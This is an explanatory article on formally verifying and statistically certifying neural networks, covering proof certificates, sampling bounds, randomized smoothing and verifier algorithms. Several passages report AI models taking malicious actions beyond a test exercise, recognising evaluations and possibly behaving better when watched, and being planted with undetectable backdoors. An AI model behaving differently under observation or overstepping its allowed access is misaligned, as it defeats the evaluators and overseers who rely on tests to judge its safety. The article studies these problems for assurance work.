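# Formal verification of learned AI systems and the size of certificates of their behaviour

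## What a certificate of a model's behaviour is

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a program behaves. Unlike testing, which checks only some inputs, a proof covers every input of a given kind. Engineers developed the method for processors, compilers and other systems that people design by hand, and researchers have since extended it to neural networks. Networks pose an extra difficulty because nobody writes their behaviour down. A training procedure adjusts a network's numbers, anywhere from a few thousand to many billions of them, until the outputs fit a set of examples, and a proof has to start from the resulting numbers.

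A certificate is data that lets somebody else confirm such a proof without repeating the search for it.

### Networks and their properties

After training, a neural network is an ordinary mathematical function. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) writes it as f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as the pixel values of an image, and θ is a list of constant real numbers called parameters or weights. A classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, computes one number per class and picks the class with the largest. In the simplest design, the feed-forward network, each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum, commonly ReLU, the function max(0, z). Anyone who has the weights can compute the output for a given input, but it is much harder to establish something that holds for all inputs.

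A property, or specification, is a precise statement about a model's outputs over a stated set or distribution of inputs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual form: a condition Φ on the input and a condition Ψ on the output. The network N has the property if Ψ(N(x)) holds for every x that satisfies Φ(x). Consider a toy network with two inputs, both between 0 and 1, and the output

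y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The property "y never exceeds 2" has a one-line proof for this network, since x₁ + x₂ is at most 2 and the subtracted term is never negative. The claim "y never exceeds 1" is false, because the input (1, 1) gives y = 2 − 0 = 2.

Most work on real networks concerns local properties, which are statements about inputs near one given input. The standard case is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image x₀, for a small number ε, if every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε receives the same label as x₀. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a report on the field's annual contest, gives one image of a handwritten digit with one value of ε as its example of a test problem. A proof of local robustness covers an enormous number of images,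 but they are all near-copies of x₀, and the proof implies nothing about images outside that range.

A global property concerns the whole input domain or distribution. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, work with statements of the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where t is an input drawn from a stated distribution, l its correct label, M the model and f a score. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the statement reads "accuracy over all inputs is at least b". Their model is a very small transformer (the architecture behind language models) that reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest.

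Robustness also has a global version, which requires that no two nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space, receive very different outputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) classes this as a relational property because it links several runs of the network. A proof therefore has to follow two unknown inputs through the network together, and this difficulty has limited the size of the networks verified so far. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), the best earlier method for one such property could handle 15 ReLU neurons, and the new method handles 500.

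Stating a property precisely also takes care. Verifiers read properties in a shared language, VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) found in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the language's first version had neither a formal syntax nor a formal meaning, so different tools had adopted incompatible variants. Users also had no way to specify what kind of numbers they meant. Deployed networks calculate in floating point, with rounding at every step, while many verifiers treat the same network as a function on exact real numbers. The deployed program can therefore contain an error even when a proof about the exact function is correct.

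### Proof-carrying code

Operating-systems research from the 1990s gives the clearest example of the division of labour behind certificates. An operating system's kernel sometimes runs code supplied by an application, such as a packet filter, which looks at each incoming network packet and decides whether to pass it to the application. The filter runs fast inside the kernel, but a faulty or malicious one could overwrite anything in memory. The kernel could interpret the filter one instruction at a time and check each step, but this is slow. It could require a cryptographic signature, but a signature only establishes who produced the code, which may be faulty even if that person is trustworthy.

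Necula and Lee proposed in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) that the supplier should send a proof with the code. Necula worked out the theory in more detail in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997).

1. The host publishes a safety policy. For packet filters the policy allows reading only from the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, writing only to the scratch area, and jumping only forwards in the code; it also puts certain processor registers off limits.
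2. A mechanical procedure turns the code and the policy into one logical formula. It starts at the last instruction and works backwards, and every memory access adds the condition that the address is a permitted one. If the formula is true, the code cannot break the policy.
3. The supplier finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the code.
4. The host computes the formula again from the code it has received, checks the attached proof line by line, and then runs the code at full speed with no further checks.

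Because the host recomputes the formula itself, an attacker can't get unsafe code accepted by tampering with it. Altering the code normally changes the formula, so the old proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered code is also safe.

In the terms used for neural networks, the supplier's proof-finding program is the prover, the attached proof is the certificate, and the host's program is the checker. The prover may be huge, full of errors or hostile. The checker must be correct, so it should be small. Necula and Lee's was about five pages of C. The host must also trust its own policy and the procedure that generates the formula.

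A checker is sound if it never accepts a false statement, and complete if, given enough time, it can settle every statement of the kind in question. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) applies the same terms to verifiers that search for proofs about networks. It calls a verifier sound if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples genuine, and complete if it finds a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Unsoundness is the more serious failure, because a checker that accepts a bad certificate gives false assurance. A checker that rejects a correct certificate only leaves a true statement unconfirmed, which Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, counts as a loss of coverage, not of soundness. The scoring at VNN-COMP reflects this difference, with 10 points for a correct answer, none for running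 out of time, and minus 150 for a wrong answer.

Even small checkers sometimes fail. Philipp found soundness defects in three proof checkers and in five solvers, the large programs whose answers such checkers are meant to check. Lean, a system that people and AI models use to write machine-checked mathematical proofs, also had a failure in the summer of 2026. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), a malicious program could make the kernel, Lean's central proof checker, accept a proof of "False", from which anything can be proved. A second checker, written by other programmers, did not have this bug but had a different one. Ramana Kumar, who had discovered the kernel bug, demonstrated a proof that exploited both.

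The remedy was a checker that had itself been proved consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes this checker, con-leche, and explains that an AI model wrote both it and the proof under close human supervision. The guarantee still depends on the consistency of set theory, the older kernel that checked the consistency proof, and the compiler. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how, within weeks, mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. They could check the proof without judging the AI's reliability.

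No checker can repair a badly chosen property. Philipp freezes each specification after review so that the AI agents writing the proofs cannot weaken it, but concedes that a wrong specification can be frozen too. Authors also use the word "certificate" loosely, and a certificate may cover only a few inputs. In *BlockCert*, Andric (2025) issues "certificates" for pieces of language models. Each one records how closely a copy of a piece matches the original on a fixed set of prompts, and a checker can replay the measurement. In one experiment on GPT-2 small, that set contained two prompts, so the certificate confirmed the match only on those two. Andric also distinguishes these replayable measurements from a formal proof over all inputs.

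### Refuting a claim and proving it

Suppose a company claims that no small change to a certain image alters the label its network assigns. A single slightly altered image that gets a different label would disprove the claim, and anyone could check it by running the network. It is not obvious what the company could provide to prove the claim if it is true, because however many altered images it shows getting the same label, a sceptic can ask about the others.

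The rules of VNN-COMP reflect this asymmetry. When two verifiers disagree, Kaulen and colleagues place the burden of proof on the one that answers "violated", and count its answer as correct if and only if it supplies a valid counterexample. A verifier that answers "holds" has no comparable file to submit. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues note in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* that how to provide evidence for "holds" was an open question for ReLU networks until Isac and others adapted a classical theorem about linear inequalities.

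Evidence that something does not exist has to replace a list of cases with reasoning, and Philipp gives an example small enough to follow in full. Two variables x and y may each be true or false, subject to four demands:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No assignment satisfies all four demands, and the certificate proves this in two steps. First, x must be true, because if it were false, demand 1 would require y to be true and demand 2 would then fail. Second, since x is true, demand 3 requires y to be true, and demand 4 fails. Each step names the demands it uses, in order, so the checker never has to search. With two variables, the gain over trying all four assignments is trivial. With 300 variables, there are 2³⁰⁰ assignments, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A certificate of the same kind may still be short, but it may also be extremely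 long. Complexity theorists have reasons to expect that the classes NP and coNP differ, and if they do, some true statements of this form have no short proof.

Global accuracy is harder both to prove and to refute. The transformer that picks the largest of four numbers has 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a single wrong answer lowers its accuracy by about six millionths of a percentage point. To refute with certainty the claim that accuracy is at least 99%, a critic would have to show 167,773 mistakes. A random sample would settle the question with far less work in practice, but its statistical guarantee leaves some chance of error.

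### How to measure the size of a certificate

A certificate can be "short" in three senses: it takes few bits to store, little time to check, or little effort to produce. Necula and Lee report all three measures for their packet filters. The proofs were about three times as large as the code, and the complete files were 400 to 1,200 bytes. Checking took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no human help, thousands of times longer than checking it. That imbalance is welcome because the supplier searches for the proof only once, while every host has to check it. One filter ran enough faster than the usual interpreted filter to make up for its checking time after 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of traffic on the network where they measured it.

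A certificate can be small by one of the three measures and large by another. The one-sentence instruction "Run the model on every input and count the right answers" is a complete recipe for certifying accuracy, but following it means running the model on every input. Gross and colleagues therefore approximate the length of a proof by the length of the calculation that a checker has to carry out. Improving one measure can also make another worse. For certificates of neural networks, the best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) cuts storage by 37 to 82% and checking time by 30 to 88%, but makes the original verification take 7 to 20% longer.

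A certificate's size means little until it is compared with something, such as the number of possible inputs or the number of parameters. The small transformer has 64 possible tokens, 4 positions and an internal width of 32, so it has 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible inputs. Its tables for reading and writing tokens hold 2 × 64 × 32 = 4,096 numbers, its four attention matrices hold another 4 × 32 × 32 = 4,096, and its table of positions holds 4 × 32 = 128, for a total of 8,320 parameters. Reading five tokens instead of four would require only 32 more parameters but would multiply the number of inputs by 64, to over a billion. A network that reads 28 by 28 pixel grey-scale images, with 256 shades per pixel, has roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible inputs. A certificate that works through the inputs one at a time is therefore infeasible for any network of practical interest.

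The bound "accuracy is at least 0%" is true of every model, so it needs no certificate. Gross and colleagues put this vacuous bound at one end of a scale and the exhaustive check, which gives an exact answer but has the longest proof, at the other. Useful certificates have to lie somewhere in between, strong enough to be informative and short enough to check. It is unclear how short they can be for a network with billions of parameters. The weights hold everything the network has learned, both regularities and exceptions, and if a proof of good behaviour has to account for most of it, the certificate may be as large as the network itself.

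## What testing and sampling can establish

Testing can be used on a network of eight thousand parameters or a trillion, because the tester only has to run it. The strength of the conclusion depends on the number of runs and how the tester chose the inputs, not on the network's size.

### What a clean run of tests implies

Suppose a model fails on an unknown share p of its inputs. If a tester draws n inputs independently, the probability that none of them produces a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large this probability is tiny, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

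(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. Three hundred tests without a failure therefore support a bound of 1%, and three thousand support a bound of 0.1%. A bound of one in a billion needs about three billion tests, which would take 95 years at one test per second. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only about 2.3 times as many tests, because it replaces the 3 with 6.9.

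The 95% confidence level means that a tester who applies the procedure to many models will state too low a bound for at most 5% of them, not that a particular model has a 95% chance of being safe.

For runs that contain failures, statisticians use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the same binomial arithmetic. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give its upper end after n tests without a failure as 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. At α = 0.05 this is about 3.7/n, slightly weaker than 3/n because half of the permitted error in a two-sided interval applies to its lower end.

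Before OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past work and had an automated monitor grade Astra's behaviour from 0 to 4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 34 runs received a grade of 3 or higher, and none received a 4, the grade for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks count as independent draws, the rate of grade-4 flags is at most about 1 in 18,000, or 55 per million tasks, with 95% confidence. This bound does not account for severe actions that the monitor missed.

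### Statistical certificates for language models

A test with no failures becomes a certificate if the tester fixes the property and the input distribution in advance. *Lumos* (2025) does this for systems built on language models. A typical specification requires that a response be safe with probability at least 0.99 when the prompt is drawn from a stated distribution of prompts that tend to elicit harm. The tester draws N prompts independently, counts the k safe responses and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval from k and N. With a one-sided interval, 299 prompts with no unsafe response are enough to establish the 0.99 bound at 95% confidence.

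This specification involves two probabilities. The 0.99 is a share of prompts, so the property itself allows some failures. The 95% reflects chance in the sampling, and it would remain even if the property required safety on every prompt.

Such a certificate takes little storage however large the model is. It can consist of the prompts, the random seeds and the responses, and a checker can rerun the model on the same prompts. But the checker can't tell from this whether the tester drew the prompts honestly or discarded the ones that went badly. A checker who doubts the tester's honesty has to draw a fresh sample.

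Language models add a second source of chance, because they usually choose each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution. The same prompt can produce a harmless answer a million times and then a harmful one. Nazeri and colleagues ask how likely a harmful answer is for one fixed prompt. Every possible answer is a path through a tree in which each branch is a possible next token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful paths would give the exact probability of a harmful answer, but the tree is far too large to search.

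A lower bound requires searching only part of the tree. If a search finds harmful answers that do not overlap, the probability of harm is at least the sum of their probabilities. This bound needs no confidence level and holds however the search is guided, so the search can follow an unproven hint. Nazeri and colleagues use a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to accompany harmful text. With a budget of 1,000 tokens on a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, they proved in one setting that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answer and gave an upper bound of about 5%.

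Those two numbers differ by a factor of more than 100,000, and the search can only raise the smaller one, not lower the larger one. The result also depends on the program that determines what counts as harmful. In most of these experiments, that program checked only for words from a short list.

Importance sampling offers a cheaper estimate of the probability itself. A tester draws answers from an altered model that misbehaves often, then weights each answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and the altered model. If a harmful answer has probability 10⁻⁶ in the original and 0.1 in the altered model, it appears often and counts with weight 10⁻⁵. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use unsafe versions of language models in this way. Nazeri and colleagues point out that the resulting estimates need fewer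 samples but have no guarantee of accuracy. A harmful answer that both models give rarely can be missing from the sample altogether. (Researchers also try to estimate rare events from a model's internal structure, with no sampling of the event.)

### Whether a test resembles use

The bound of 3/n depends on the assumptions that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in deployment and that the model behaves the same way in both settings.

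Small differences between distributions can change a failure rate greatly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Because the rate depends on the wording, neither figure is the model's general failure rate. Replaying past work, as OpenAI did, reduces this problem but does not remove it. OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from its customers' tasks. Its replays also used other software to imitate the tools that Astra called. When a judge model had to pick the genuine run from a pair, it chose the replayed one 42.6% of the time, compared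 with the 50% expected if the imitation were perfect.

The second assumption has become harder to defend because models can often recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest.

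A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so evaluators also search the reasoning that models write before answering. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, 9.6% of Astra's runs contained signs of evaluation awareness, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, used scenarios designed to tempt models into misbehaving. It found such signs in 41.1% of Astra's runs and 27.7% of runs by the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these scenarios were not substantial evidence that it was aligned or misaligned.

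The rate has not risen steadily. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that earlier in 2026 the rate fell in Apollo's tests from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo warned that the awareness might only have become less visible. Its two figures for GPT-5.5 also differ widely, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the tests and settings. OpenAI measured a broader category, written reasoning about how a run will be graded or monitored, and found more of it in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests and less on others.

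A model's written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often it is aware of being tested. Li and colleagues report that models that do not reason in writing mention a test less than 1% of the time, but they do not obviously behave as though they were unaware of it. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 4a*, an outsider's summary of Anthropic's alignment assessment, gives a figure of about 29%, based on evidence from inside the network. The two figures are not directly comparable, but evidence from inside the network can reveal awareness that does not appear in a transcript.

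Awareness of being tested affects the bound only if it changes behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which safety-relevant behaviour shifted when researchers strengthened or removed the internal signals linked to awareness. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests, behaves well in all of those, and behaves in the rest as it would in use. Then only (1 − r)n tests are informative, and the bound becomes 3/((1 − r)n). With r = 41.1%, it rises from 3/n to about 5.1/n, which is tolerable. But if the model recognises precisely the tests it would otherwise have failed, a clean run is no evidence of how it will behave in use, however large n is. Dangerous scenarios may well be the easiest to recognise, since testers have to invent them.

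### Good averages and bad worst cases

Even when a test is perfectly representative and the model cannot recognise it, sampling measures only how often failures occur. It does not show whether an input that causes a failure exists near a given input, and an adversary can search for such an input instead of drawing at random.

*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) constructs families of data distributions for which some network classifies every training and test example correctly, yet an arbitrarily small change to the input flips its answer on nearly half of them. With 10,000 examples, at least 4,500 are unstable in this way, except with probability e⁻⁵⁰. Another network with the same architecture, whose weights can be arbitrarily close to the first network's, is just as accurate and is stable on every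 example.

A classifier with a single input shows how this can happen. Suppose that all examples of class 1 lie at x = 1 and all examples of class 0 at x = 1.5. Network A outputs 1 when β − βx ≥ 0, and network B outputs 1 when 1.1β − βx ≥ 0, where β is a small positive number. Both classify every example correctly, so no test on these examples can distinguish them. But A's decision boundary is at x = 1, so the slightest increase in x changes its output for class 1 examples. B's boundary is at x = 1.1, so changing any example by less than 0.1 leaves its output the same. The networks differ in only one parameter, by 0.1β, which is 0.0001 when β = 0.001 and shrinks with β. A proof about one network therefore need not hold for a near-copy of it.

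The theorem rules out any general inference from high test accuracy to stability, but it concerns specially constructed distributions and networks that end in a hard threshold, and it does not imply that ordinary training produces such bad cases. Bastounis and colleagues also show that a network can be proved stable around every available example and still be unstable at a future one. The probability of drawing such an unstable point can shrink exponentially with the number of input dimensions, and in such cases the sample needed to reveal the problem grows exponentially.

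Failures can also be deliberate. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a model and can trigger with a secret change to the input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester will find by running the model, assuming that secure digital signatures exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. The tester will not find even one input on which the backdoored model and an honest one disagree, although the holder of the secret can change the output by slightly altering any input. They also showed that, for certain training methods, inspecting the weights does not help either. The 3/n bound still holds for such a model on ordinary inputs, but it gives no protection against the person with the secret.

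### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can support a worst-case guarantee if the tester changes the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the standard method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It turns any classifier f into a new one, g. To classify an image x, g applies f to many copies of x, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and returns the class that f outputs most often.

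If f returns that class with probability at least p on noisy copies of x, with p above one half, then g gives the same answer for every image within the Euclidean distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of f's answers. Moving the image by a distance d shifts the cloud of noisy copies by d, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily when d is small compared with σ. The probability of the winning class falls fastest if a flat boundary separates the region where f returns that class from the rest, and the image moves straight towards the boundary. The probability then drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other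 arrangement is at least as favourable, so the proof does not depend on what happens inside f and applies to networks of any size.

Within a radius of 1.16, an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn one pixel of a grey-scale image from black to white. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the change moves each number by 0.003, which is less than the step between adjacent shades on the usual 256-shade scale. Cohen and colleagues reported that their smoothed classifier gave the right answer with a certified radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

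The guarantee is partly statistical, because nobody can compute p exactly and testers must estimate it from samples. If 299 noisy copies all receive the same label, they establish p ≥ 0.99 with 95% confidence, by the arithmetic behind 3/n. Doubling the radius at the same σ requires p to be above 0.999998, which takes about 1.8 million copies to establish, all with the same label. A larger σ also gives a larger radius, but it blurs the image and makes f less accurate.

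The guarantee covers only g. A tiny change to an image may still change the output of the original network f, so getting the protection requires deploying g, which runs f many times per prediction. The certificate covers every image within the radius, including those an adversary chooses.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, relax this last requirement and ask for a property to hold on at least a share γ of the inputs in a region. This is one form of probabilistic certification. Their application is compression, where engineers shrink a network to fit a small device and need to know that its outputs stay within ε of the original's. A strict check rejects a compressed network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs just as it rejects one that deviates on 10%. SimCert does not run tests. It calculates from the weights an upper and a lower limit on the difference between the two networks, then uses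 a general inequality about random variables to bound how often the difference exceeds ε. (The limits come from methods that verifiers use for worst-case proofs.)

General inequalities can give much weaker guarantees than the available information supports. In one illustration with a single, uniformly distributed input variable, the older inequality guarantees agreement on at least 13.9% of inputs and SimCert's on at least 23.6%, while direct calculation from the same limits gives 78%. Direct calculation quickly becomes hard as the number of variables grows, which is why such methods use general inequalities despite the weaker guarantees.

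### Short descriptions and generalisation

The methods so far need either fresh inputs or access to the weights of a finished model. Other results derive a guarantee about new data from performance on the training data. Training error alone is a poor guide, because training selected the model for doing well on those examples. These results therefore add a correction to the training error that depends on how many other models training could have selected. Limiting the length of a model's description limits this number, because few models have short descriptions.

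Suppose that before training somebody fixes a binary code that can describe any model under consideration, and that model h takes L(h) bits. For one model chosen in advance, the probability that its error on n independent examples is lower than its true error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. The next step is to divide the total permitted chance of error, δ, among all the models and give each a share of δ × 2^(−L(h)). In a code where no description is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most δ. Solving for t gives a bound that holds for all models at once, including whichever one training selects:

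true error ≤ training error + √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A model with a shorter description gets a larger share of δ, so its correction is smaller. With ten million training examples and δ = 0.05, a model that fits into a million bits has a true error at most 19 percentage points above its training error. A network of 124 million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes about two billion bits. Its correction is more than 800 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous.

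PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") generalise this argument. They compare a distribution P over models, fixed before training, with a distribution Q that training produces. They replace the number of bits with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, which measures how far training has moved the distribution from P. If Q is a single model h and P gives it the probability 2^(−L(h)), the divergence is L(h) ln 2, the same quantity as before.

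Researchers have to compress language models severely to get useful bounds on their error. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues did this in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024) for models the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). They restricted training to a small set of adjustable numbers and stored those at low precision. Their best bound guaranteed that the model's first guess at the next token is wrong at most 96.4% of the time, where a uniform guess among about 50,000 tokens is wrong 99.998% of the time. They also guaranteed that encoding a token with the model's predictions takes at most 12.1 bits on average, against 15.6 for uniform guessing. Both bounds are better than uniform guessing but very weak, since an ordinary model of that size needs fewer than 5 bits per token on fresh text.

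Later in 2024, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues extended the approach in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* by counting each training token, rather than each document, as a data point. This raises n so much that milder compression is enough for non-vacuous bounds, which they obtained for a compressed version of LLaMA2-70B. These bounds have a narrower scope than the earlier ones, since they cover only the average next-token error in contexts that occur in the training data.

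A developer who can collect new data gets a much tighter bound from a fresh test, because a model fixed before the test needs no correction for selection. Ten million fresh examples reduce the uncertainty from 19 percentage points to 0.04. Compression bounds also concern average error, so they rule out backdoors and unstable points no better than a test does. They hold only for the compressed model, and a checker needs the model's full description to confirm the description's length. At two bits per parameter, the description of a 70-billion-parameter model still takes 17.5 gigabytes.

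## How a verifier proves a property of a trained network

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to settle a property by calculating from the weights. A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to show the main methods:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the claim is that y never exceeds 2.5. This is true because the largest possible output is 2, which the network reaches whenever x₁ = 1. A verifier has to prove the claim without trying infinitely many inputs.

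### Bounding every neuron

Interval propagation carries a lower and an upper limit for each number through the network. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The limit of 4 is correct but too weak to prove the claim. For y to reach 4, x₂ would have to be 1 in h₁ and −1 in h₂, but the intervals no longer record that both neurons use the same x₂. The online guide *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* points out that such errors build up from layer to layer, which makes plain intervals nearly useless for deep networks.

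A relaxation replaces a network's exact computation by a simpler set that contains every possible result. Intervals are the crudest example. Linear relaxations are tighter because they bound each neuron by a straight-line function of its input. Suppose the input z of a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. The graph of ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then rises to (u, u), so it never goes above the line that joins its two ends:

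ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, this gives ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Applying it to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two occurrences of x₂ cancel, which interval arithmetic could not achieve. The bound drops from 4 to 3, still short of 2.5.

CROWN, a widely used method, does the same for deep networks. It starts at the output and replaces the neurons of each layer with linear bounds in terms of the layer before, until only the inputs remain. Where a neuron enters with a negative weight, CROWN needs a lower bound on it, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid. A successor, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. If a neuron's input cannot change sign within the region, ReLU equals either 0 or z there, so the linear bound is exact. Researchers call such a neuron stable, and all the looseness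 in the final bound comes from the unstable neurons.

Other verifiers use zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* defines a zonotope as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving along each of several fixed directions by any amount between −1 and 1. Neurons that depend on the same input share a direction, so the zonotope preserves that dependence. For the example network, the usual zonotope method gives −1 ≤ y ≤ 3. The upper bound equals that of the linear relaxation, but the lower bound is worse than the interval bound of 0.

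All these methods are sound, because their sets contain every output the network can produce, but none is complete. If the bound is 3, the claim may be false or the relaxation may be too loose, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound removes this uncertainty by dividing the problem into cases and bounding each one. A natural way to divide it is by the sign of a neuron's input, because a ReLU with a known sign is linear. For the example network, the search produces this tree:

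- No assumption: y ≤ 3, undecided.
  - x₁ + x₂ < 0: h₁ is 0, so y = h₂ ≤ 2. Proved.
  - x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0: h₁ is x₁ + x₂, and the line bound on h₂ gives y ≤ (3x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 3. Undecided.
    - x₁ − x₂ < 0: h₂ is 0, so y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. Proved.
    - x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0: y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≤ 2. Proved.

Every input falls into one of the three proved cases, so y ≤ 2 throughout and the claim holds. Two neurons have four combinations of signs, but the verifier needed only three cases because the first was settled without a decision on h₂. (Each case can also carry its own small proof for a checker to confirm.)

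If the claim is false, the same search finds a counterexample. Once every sign is fixed, the network is linear, so its exact maximum and an input that attains it can be found by linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints. For the false claim y ≤ 1.9, the last case gives the input (1, 0), where y = 2. Branch and bound on ReLU networks is therefore complete in exact arithmetic, but k unstable neurons can require up to 2ᵏ cases. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. With a time limit, even a complete verifier leaves some claims undecided.

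Much of the research on verifiers aims to keep the tree small. After a split, verifiers recompute the bounds on all neurons, which can make further neurons stable (*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, 2026). Fixing a neuron's sign removes its relaxation error, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats the choice of which error to remove next as the main factor in how far the method scales. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* reports tree sizes between 163 and 2,535 for five small image classifiers. Because bounds seldom get worse along a path of the tree, its method fixes several neurons at once and skips the cases in between, which cut average running time by 17 to 30%.

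A case assumption can also tighten a linear bound directly. If a case assumes that x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the verifier can add β(x₁ + x₂) to an upper bound for any β ≥ 0, and the bound stays valid within that case. A well-chosen β may lower the bound's maximum over the whole input region. β-CROWN uses this idea, which lets a graphics processor handle many cases in parallel without solving a separate linear program for each.

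A verifier can also split the input region. If it splits the example's region at x₁ = 0, the line bounds give y ≤ 4/3 on the left half, which proves the property there. On the right half they give y ≤ 8/3, which is slightly too high. Splitting the right half at x₂ = 0 leaves two squares, each with a bound of exactly 2.5, so this proof also takes three cases. Input splitting works well for networks with a handful of inputs but badly for images, which have thousands of input dimensions to split.

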